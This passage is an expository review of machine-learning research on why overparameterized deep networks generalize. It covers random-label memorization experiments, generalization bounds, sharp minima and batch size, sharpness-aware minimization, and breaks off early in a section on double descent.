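# Why deep networks generalize: five ICLR papers on memorization, sharp minima, double descent and scaling

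## Networks that memorize random labels

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers. In image classification, each example pairs a picture with a label such as "frog" or "truck". A neural network turns the picture into a prediction through layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of training examples, calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions) on that batch, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

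Training error is the share of training examples that the finished model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among held-out examples from the same source, and is what matters in use. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere.

Deep networks often had far more parameters than training examples and still did well on new examples, contrary to the textbook account of overfitting. That account tied overfitting to capacity, the range of input-label assignments a model can fit. A model with too little capacity misses real patterns, and one with too much also fits the noise, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve as capacity increases. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) summarized the traditional expectation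 that a model with more parameters than training examples can memorize each example and will then do badly on new ones.

Five papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading annual machine-learning conference, studied parts of this puzzle. At the 2017 conference, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) asked in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* whether limits on capacity explain low test error. Keskar and colleagues (2017) asked why training with large batches lowers accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) asked how test error changes as models grow past the point where they fit the training data perfectly. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) looked for a formula that predicts test error from the size of the model and the dataset. Caballero and colleagues (2023) looked for one that can also fit curves that change slope or direction.

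### The randomization test

The method of Zhang and colleagues comes from statistics. Train a network on real data, then train the same network, with the same settings, on a copy in which the labels are random. In the copy nothing connects picture and label, so there is nothing to learn that could carry over to new pictures. One would expect training to stall, or at least to slow down a great deal. They compared six versions of the data:

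- true labels, the original dataset;
- partly corrupted labels, where each image has a fixed probability of receiving a label drawn at random;
- random labels throughout;
- shuffled pixels, with one random rearrangement applied to every training and test image;
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian noise, with pixels drawn from a bell curve that matches the mean and variance of the real images.

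Most runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, so random guessing is 10% accurate. The networks were a small version of Inception (a Google design that slides filters across the image), a small AlexNet (an older design that also uses filters), and plain multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained without regularizers, which are techniques added to reduce overfitting.

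| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

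All five networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Changing only the labels from true to random left the small Inception network's training accuracy at 100% but lowered its test accuracy from 85.75% to 9.78%.

The networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a small constant factor, and the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the weight changes over time) needed no adjustment. The loss stayed high for a while and then fell quickly. The networks started fitting noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than real images of the same kind of object do. When only some labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the level of corruption toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So at intermediate levels, the networks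 learned the remaining signal while also memorizing the wrong labels.

The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full Inception V3 network fitted 95.20% of random labels without being retuned for the task.

### What regularizers contribute

To see whether regularizers limit this capacity in practice, Zhang and colleagues tested three: data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or recolored copies), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). On ImageNet with true labels, top-1 test accuracy, the share of images the network gets right on its first guess, was 77.84% with all three and 59.80% with none. With augmentation alone, it was 72.95%. Stopping the unregularized run when its test accuracy peaked would have given 63.16%.

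Regularizers did not prevent memorization either. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on. The one exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalization gap. Regularization still matters in practice, since removing it raises the ImageNet error rate by 18 points, from about 22% to about 40%. But random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time, so most of the network's ability to classify new images remains without regularizers, and something else must account for it.

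### Why the standard guarantees become empty

Learning theory offers generalization bounds, inequalities that cap test error with high probability. Many of them use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ can fit coin flips. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and independent random signs $\sigma_i=\pm 1$, it is

$$R(\mathcal{H})=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\sigma_2 h(x_2)+\dots+\sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

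Rademacher complexity is computed by flipping a coin for each input, finding the model in the class whose outputs agree best with the flips, and averaging that agreement over many rounds. For a two-class problem, the standard bound caps test error at training error plus this complexity, plus a term that shrinks as $n$ grows. If the class can fit any pattern of flips, every product $\sigma_i h(x_i)$ equals 1, so the complexity equals 1 and the bound caps test error at something above 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but useless. The randomization test measures this complexity almost directly, and the result was near the maximum.

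The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way, also gives no useful guarantee. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated upper bounds on it of 26 million to 187 million for networks that they trained on 55,000 images. A useful guarantee would require a VC dimension well below the number of images, but the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters.

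Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm. It measures the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any example, across all datasets. A small value guarantees a small generalization gap. But those datasets include ones with random labels, where the gap is about 90 points, so SGD run for this long on these networks cannot have a small value, and uniform stability therefore guarantees nothing about the gap, even for true labels. Two of the paper's authors, Hardt and Recht, had published a stability guarantee for SGD in 2016, but it covered only a very few passes through the data.

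### How few weights memorization needs

The experiments show that particular networks can memorize particular datasets. A theorem in the same paper shows how little this requires: for any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ numbers each, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any desired outputs. The network uses ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and computes

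$$c(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\,0\}.$$

The proof builds the weights in three steps. The first is to choose a direction $a$ that projects the inputs to $n$ different points on a line, numbered in order as $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_n$. The second is to place the thresholds between them, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. Unit $j$ then outputs zero for every point before the $j$-th. The third is to write the requirement that the outputs equal the targets $y$ as a linear system $Aw=y$, with $A_{ij}=\max\{x_i-b_j,0\}$. All entries above the diagonal are zero and all diagonal entries are positive, so the triangular matrix $A$ is invertible and a solution exists.

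Each new unit corrects the error left by the earlier ones. In an example with three points, $x=(1,2,3)$, $b=(0.5,1.5,2.5)$ and the targets are $(1,0,1)$. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so $0.5w_1=1$ and $w_1=2$. The second point requires $1.5w_1+0.5w_2=0$, so $w_2=-6$. The third gives $w_3=10$.

The network has $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ in $b$ and $n$ in $w$. Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels with three color channels, so $d=2{,}352$, and with $n=50{,}000$ the total is 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many. The theorem shows only that such weights exist. The evidence that SGD would find them comes from the experiments.

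### Linear models and the smallest norm

If capacity does not determine which solutions generalize, the training algorithm may. Zhang and colleagues studied linear models, which are easier to analyze. Let $X$ hold $n$ data points as linearly independent rows, with more features than points. Then $Xw=y$ has infinitely many solutions. The curvature of the loss, which is often proposed as a way to tell good solutions from bad, is the same at all of them.

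SGD nevertheless converges to one of these solutions. Each update adds a multiple of a single data point to the weights, so a run that starts from zero ends at a combination of the data points, $w=X^{T}\alpha$. Substituting this into $Xw=y$ gives $XX^{T}\alpha=y$, which has exactly one solution for $\alpha$. The resulting $w$ has the smallest norm (length) of any solution to $Xw=y$, because every other solution adds a component at right angles to the data points, which makes the vector longer.

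The equation uses the data only through dot products, so it also works with kernels, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, solving it without regularization gave a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a Gabor wavelet transform, which picks out edges and strokes, cut the error to 0.6%.

However, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the error halved, the opposite of what we would expect if a smaller norm meant better generalization. Zhang and colleagues concluded that minimum norm is only a very small part of the explanation. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two norms come from different sets of features, and a unit of length may not mean the same in both. The result is evidence against the norm as a general measure, but not against choosing the shortest solution once the features are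 fixed.

### Patterns first, usually

Arpit and colleagues accepted these experiments but challenged the interpretation that networks might also handle real data by brute memorization. They trained a perceptron for one epoch from each of 100 random starts. On real data, it classified some examples correctly almost every time and others almost never, as one would expect if only some examples fit a common pattern. Success rates varied much less between examples when the data was noise.

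They then replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones and tracked accuracy throughout training. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. Dropout could slow the memorization of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, so regularizers were more useful than the earlier results suggested. The amount of memorization therefore depends on the data as well as on the network and the algorithm. They acknowledged that it remained unclear why networks find solutions that carry over to new data.

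Networks do not always learn patterns before they memorize. In at least one toy task, they do so only when the pattern is quicker to learn. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on division modulo a prime number. They timed how long each size of model took to generalize and how long it took to memorize an equal quantity of random labels. Small models generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set. Larger models memorized faster than they generalized, and they fitted the training set first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which the delay appeared, though with a consistent offset.

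### Bounds that look at the trained network

Rademacher complexity and VC dimension judge everything a network could have become. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, judge where training actually ended up. One fixes a probability distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data and a distribution $Q$ afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ training examples, the average test error $e(Q)$ of networks drawn from $Q$ satisfies

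$$e(Q)\le \hat{e}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}},$$

where $\hat{e}(Q)$ is their average training error and the KL divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If a wide region of weights around the trained network works about as well, $Q$ can be broad and the divergence stays small.

Dziugaite and Roy searched for the best such $Q$ around networks trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. For a network with 600 hidden units, the divergence was 5,144 on true labels and 201,131 on random ones. On random labels the square root is therefore about 1.35 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. On true labels, a tighter version of the inequality bounded test error at 16.1%, and the bounds for larger networks were as high as 22.3%. These bounds are loose, since measured error was about 3%. They are also for networks with randomly perturbed weights, and the task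 is easy. Still, the divergence separates true labels from random ones, which the older measures could not do.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses results like these to argue that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. Wilson's simplest tool is a bound that grows with the model's compressed file size. If a model trained on $n$ examples compresses to $C$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to small corrections, its test error is at most its training error plus $\sqrt{(C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/2n}$. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. In the randomization test, 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a file that reproduces them all can hardly be smaller. The square root is then about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.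 For real CIFAR-10 labels, Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the test error of a model with millions of parameters.

Other kinds of models behave the same way. Wilson fitted a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial gave sensible curves on structured data and could also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduced the CIFAR-10 results with partly corrupted labels. It fitted every label, and its test accuracy declined steadily as the noise increased. Wilson says these models share a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent almost anything but favor simple solutions.

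Wilson agrees with the 2017 paper by Zhang and colleagues that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail, but disputes its closing claim that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson is right that the frameworks already existed, but the claim was more reasonable at the time than it looks now. Dziugaite and Roy published their bounds in response to the randomization test, and believed they were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. A bound of this type shows that a trained network is simple, but doesn't explain why training produced a simple one. Wilson lists why larger models lean more strongly toward compressible solutions as an open question.

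### Guarantees for language models

Compression bounds now extend to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Earlier work counted each document as one data point. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token instead, which gave them 1.2 trillion data points. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed to 2 bits per weight, their upper bound on the error rate of the model's first guess was 47.50% with 7 billion parameters and 58.26% with 70 billion. Random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The guarantee covers only fresh next tokens after contexts already in the dataset.

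In those figures the larger model has the weaker guarantee because its file is bigger and the dataset is the same. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) increased the data with model size, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and found that the bounds tighten as the open Pythia models get larger. In their worked example, the generalization gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for random guessing. The improvement is modest because the largest terms in the bound do not shrink when the number of bits per weight is fixed. Finzi and colleagues also say that their argument does not explain why the models' complexity is low.

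*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also objects that a bound for a compressed model may not hold for the original. To avoid this problem, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound the error of a simpler stand-in model and add the rate at which it disagrees with the original on unlabeled data. The result applies to the unmodified network but requires extra data.

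### How much a language model can memorize

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) also measured memorization in bits, by training small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no bit helps to predict another, so the number of bits that the trained model saves in encoding the data is the amount it has memorized. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for weights stored in 32. These are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best weights.

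The number of bits a network can memorize per parameter depends on the set-up. Song and Ye measured 0.785 bits for random labels in their small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for synthetic facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, though this may be an underestimate.

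By any of these measures, the 2017 networks had more capacity than they needed to memorize their labels. The random CIFAR-10 labels come to about a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on far more data than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up around 7 terabytes on disk. At 3.6 bits per parameter, if that rate holds at such a size, the model could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of its training data.

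## Batch size and sharp minima

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these solutions have lower test error than others. Batch size affects which solution training finds. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, presented at ICLR 2017, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) asked why large batches lead to solutions with higher test error.

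Engineers wanted large batches because they suit parallel computing. Each SGD update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so processors can only share the work within a single update, and a batch of 256 examples gives them little to share. In an idealized example from Keskar and colleagues, small-batch training runs at 20% parallel efficiency and batches ten times as large run at 100%. Each large-batch update then takes twice as long, so large batches save time if they need fewer than half as many updates. But practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data, by as much as five percentage points in the paper's experiments. The paper calls this drop the "generalization gap", but "large-batch accuracy loss" is a clearer name because the drop is not the difference between test and training error.

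### Six networks, two batch sizes

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. They trained each network five times with batches of 256 and five times with batches of 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10), and stopped only when the training loss no longer improved. Two networks were fully connected, one for MNIST digits and one for TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. The other four were convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image. They used a shallow design and a deep one, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

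| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch 256 (%) | Test accuracy, batch 10% of data (%) | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, batch 10% of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
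| Shallow, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so the large-batch runs did fit the data. Their test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights move slightly. For weights $x$ and training loss $f$, it is

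$$\phi=100\times\frac{\max_{y\in C_\epsilon} f(x+y)-f(x)}{1+f(x)},$$

where the box $C_\epsilon$ lets each weight $x_i$ move by at most $\epsilon(|x_i|+1)$. The table uses $\epsilon=0.001$. For the deep CIFAR-100 network, a sharpness of 421.84 means that somewhere in this tiny box the loss is higher by at least 4.2. Guessing evenly among 100 classes gives a loss of about 4.6, so a change of roughly 0.001 in each weight can undo most of the training. At the small-batch solution, the same box raises the loss by only about 0.13.

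Finding the true maximum loss near a minimum takes too much computation for a large network, so Keskar and colleagues ran ten steps of an optimizer and took the highest loss it reached. As a check, they repeated the search within 100 random directions, where the deep CIFAR-100 network had a sharpness of 6.05 with small-batch training and 72.99 with large-batch training. The large-batch minima were steep in only about 5% of directions and fairly flat in the rest.

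The large-batch solution was sharper for all six networks, but the size of the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of how much accuracy was lost. On MNIST, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while for the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

### Noise as the proposed mechanism

The gradient from a batch is an average over its examples, so it is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and the noise shrinks as the batch grows. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch training pushes the weights out of sharp, narrow basins in the loss until they reach one wide enough that the noise no longer carries them out. With large batches the noise is too weak, and the weights settle in a sharp basin near the start. Small-batch solutions did lie 3 to 10 times as far from the starting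 weights as large-batch solutions did. Test accuracy also dropped markedly above a certain batch size, about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and 15,000 for the speech network.

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already developed the idea that flat minima have lower test error. At a flat minimum the weights need less precision, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe, and simpler descriptions should generalize better to new data. PAC-Bayes bounds use a similar idea, since they are tighter when good weights fill a wide region.

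A warm-start experiment supports the mechanism. Keskar and colleagues trained a network with batches of 256 for 100 epochs and saved the weights after each epoch. They then trained from each of these 100 starting points for another 100 epochs with large batches. Starting points from the first few epochs led to sharp minima and poor accuracy. Later ones led to flatter minima and better accuracy, as if the small batches had already found a wide basin and the large batches only had to descend into it. But sharpness and accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot show that one caused the other.

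### When sharpness and accuracy come apart

The paper's appendix has cases where sharpness and test accuracy did not change together. Keskar and colleagues tried to improve large-batch training by augmenting the data with reflected, rotated and shifted copies of the images. Large batches then reached 65.88% accuracy on the deep CIFAR-100 network, against 63.05% for small batches, and 90.26% against 89.82% on the deep CIFAR-10 network. The large-batch minima still had sharpness values of 271.06 and 468.65, which are lower than without augmentation but more than 20 times the small-batch values in the table.

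A second remedy penalized each update for moving far from the current weights. It raised the speech network's large-batch accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, but sharpness also tripled, from 310.64 to 928.40. Keskar and colleagues concluded that such methods do not fully correct the problem, because the minima remain sharp. The results can also be read as evidence that sharpness caused only part of the problem, or none of it.

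The linear models of Zhang and colleagues give a cleaner counterexample, because every solution that fits the data has the same curvature. Suppose the only training example has features $(1,1)$ and target 2. The squared loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, and its second derivatives are all 2 for any weights. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(5,-3)$ both fit perfectly and have the same curvature, but for a new example with features $(1,0)$ the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 5.

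### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function, and so have the same test error, even when one is at a far sharper minimum than the other.

The simplest illustration is a model that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum. The matrix of second derivatives there is

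$$\begin{pmatrix}2w_2^2 & 2\\ 2 & 2w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. At $(1,1)$ this is 4. At $(10,0.1)$ it is about 200, although the function is the same.

The weights of a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing its output, by multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights out of it by $\alpha$. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, as long as it is not zero to begin with. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network with nonzero weights in both layers, so every such minimum counts as flat.

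Keskar's box grows with the weights, which weakens the objection. In the two-weight example, the highest loss in the box is close to $\epsilon^2(2+|w_1|+|w_2|)^2$, so with $\epsilon=0.001$ the solution at $(10,0.1)$ is about 9 times as sharp as the one at $(1,1)$, instead of 50 times. The remaining difference comes from the "+1" in the size of the box, and this difference has no upper limit, since $w_1$ can grow forever while $w_2$ shrinks. Dinh and colleagues extended their proof to Keskar's full-space measure, but could not find a similar problem with the version that searches random directions.

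The objection shows that a network can have low test error without low sharpness. Sharpness could still be a useful guide among networks trained in similar ways, because the objection does not show that training ever produces such lopsided weights.

### Too few updates

Large batches also reduce the number of weight updates. For the same number of epochs, batches of 4,096 give one thirty-second as many updates as batches of 128. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the accuracy loss to this reduction. They found that the distance of the weights from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so with few updates the weights stay close to where they began.

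They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 (256 for one network) on six networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three of them Keskar's designs. They then added three changes, one at a time:

- a learning rate increased by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which keeps the random part of each update about the same size;
- "ghost" batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside the network using groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch;
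- more epochs, so that large-batch and small-batch runs make the same number of updates.

ResNet44, a 44-layer network with shortcuts between layers, reached 92.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. Three changes, added one at a time, raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, 90.50% and then 93.07%. With all three, large batches beat small ones on five of the six networks and were 0.13 points behind on the other.

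This is strong evidence that large batches need not lower accuracy. It is weaker evidence that too few updates are the whole cause, because the first two changes added no updates and still recovered 4.4 of the 6.7 points ResNet44 lost. A shortage of updates could still have affected Keskar's networks, even though they trained until the loss stopped improving, because Hoffer and colleagues found that more training at a high learning rate kept improving final accuracy after validation error had levelled off.

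Their argument still assumes that flat minima matter and that reaching a wide one takes many steps. Large batches need up to 32 times as many epochs to make the same number of updates, so their method explained the accuracy loss but saved no time. Goyal and colleagues soon used similar techniques to show that large batches could speed up training considerably on ImageNet.

### Sharpness as a predictor and as a target

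Varying only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as batch size) can easily mislead, because the setting may change both sharpness and test error even if the two are not otherwise linked. To reduce this risk, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, varied seven settings at once, including batch size, learning rate, depth and dropout. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to the same training loss and tested how well 40 measures ranked them by generalization gap, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

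Sharpness-based measures did best overall. One based on Keskar's worst-case idea scored 0.400, and a version that scales each perturbation to the size of the weight scored 0.484. The number of parameters scored −0.175. But when only dropout varied, the first measure scored −0.359, so it tended to rank the networks in the wrong order.

If sharpness does harm accuracy, then reducing it directly should help. Keskar and colleagues had already written down the objective, which is to minimize the worst loss in a neighborhood of the weights:

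$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta).$$

They judged that solving it at every update would take too much computation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approximation that takes less, called SAM. It computes the gradient $g$ and takes a trial step uphill, $\delta=\rho\,g/\|g\|$. It then updates the original weights using the gradient at that higher point. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still cut the test error of a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet44, from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

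Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the best practical result to come out of the sharp-minima hypothesis, but it does not prove the hypothesis. Foret and colleagues dropped second-order terms from SAM's gradient for speed. When they restored those terms, accuracy got worse, even though the gradient should have followed the objective more closely. SAM may therefore help partly for reasons other than the one that motivated it.

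### Modern networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether the correlation still holds in larger networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. This removes the "+1" from Keskar's box and so fixes the rescaling problem. In the two-weight example, $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ are now equally sharp.

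Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Fifty copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds, had error rates from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual test sentences, but sharpness hardly distinguished the better copies from the worse ones. On CIFAR-10, sharpness tracked test error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, but not across groups trained differently.

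Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter minima. Flatter minima therefore accompany better accuracy when a high learning rate helps, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found that in versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, high rates went with both flatter minima and more errors on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image.

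They also analyzed a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, making it equivalent to many copies of the two-weight example. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. Which kind of sharpness predicts test error depends on the data, because a small sum is a good sign when only a few features matter, while a small maximum is a better sign when many do.

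### Removing the symmetries of transformers

Adaptive sharpness may still be the wrong measure for transformers. Their attention layers multiply two weight matrices together, and changes to the first can be undone in the second in many more ways than by rescaling individual weights. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all weight settings related by such symmetries as a single point and measures sharpness in the resulting curved space. Adaptive sharpness is a first approximation to this measure. With higher-order terms included, the measure correlated strongly with generalization in transformers for both text and images. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a chain of results that leads from the stability of SGD through this kind of flatness to a bound on generalization, and illustrates it with a two-layer network on MNIST.

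Other papers combine sharpness with a second quantity. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees that balance sharpness against the size of the weights, since a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests sixteen pairs of sharpness and complexity measures. In a range of settings, well-chosen pairs explained much of the variation in generalization, but the result depended heavily on how far the weights were moved, and some failures remained.

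In experiments with GPT-2, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that ordinary sharpness was an unreliable predictor of generalization. Under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, sharper solutions tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss. So it is not generally true that sharp minima generalize worse. It is still an open question whether some measure that is unchanged by a network's symmetries predicts test error across architectures and datasets.

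### Batch size in language-model training

Batch size still matters for language models, but mainly for efficiency. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of the critical batch size, above which performance suffers: about $22.91\times D^{0.47}$ tokens for a model trained on $D$ tokens. This is roughly 0.4 million tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4 million for a run of 152 billion, so longer runs can use larger batches.

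*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) recommends the smallest batch that keeps the hardware running at full speed. At very small batch sizes, even plain SGD was competitive with more elaborate optimizers. The proposed explanation, which doesn't involve flat minima, is that language-model training probably stops far from any minimum, where a small batch gives nearly as good an update direction as a large one for much less computation.

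Keskar's warm-start experiment suggested starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, which did become common practice. *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) notes that developers trained both GPT-3 and Llama 3 405B this way. It calls the technique a heuristic and says the effect of adapting batch sizes during language-model pretraining was still poorly understood.

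## Double descent in model size, training time and data

The networks of Zhang and colleagues had more than enough capacity to fit their training data, so they could fit it in many ways, and batch size influenced which solution training reached. A smaller network, or one trained more briefly, may be barely able to fit the data. Test error often peaks at this point, called the interpolation threshold. In double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises toward the threshold, and falls again beyond it.

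The effect is older than modern deep learning, and Wilson traces it back at least to Manfred Opper's work in the 1990s. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and showed it in decision trees, linear models with random features, and two-layer networks. They suggested that a larger class of models contains more perfect fits to the data, including simpler ones. In *Deep Double Descent*, presented at ICLR 2020, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the peak in modern networks and showed that varying the training time or the amount of data can also produce it.

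### Effective model complexity

The number of parameters alone cannot locate the peak, because longer training lets the same network fit more examples. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured the whole training procedure $T$, which includes the architecture, the optimizer and the length of training. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of samples that it can fit with nearly zero training error:

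$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\epsilon}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $S$ is a training set of $n$ samples from the data distribution $D$, $\mathrm{Error}_S$ is the trained model's average error on that set, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones, so label noise lowers the effective model complexity (EMC). Rademacher complexity does not depend on the true labels or the training procedure, so it cannot locate the peak in test error.

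Their hypothesis covers three regimes for a training set of $n$ samples:

- if the EMC is sufficiently smaller than $n$, any change that raises it lowers test error;
- if the EMC is sufficiently larger than $n$, any change that raises it also lowers test error;
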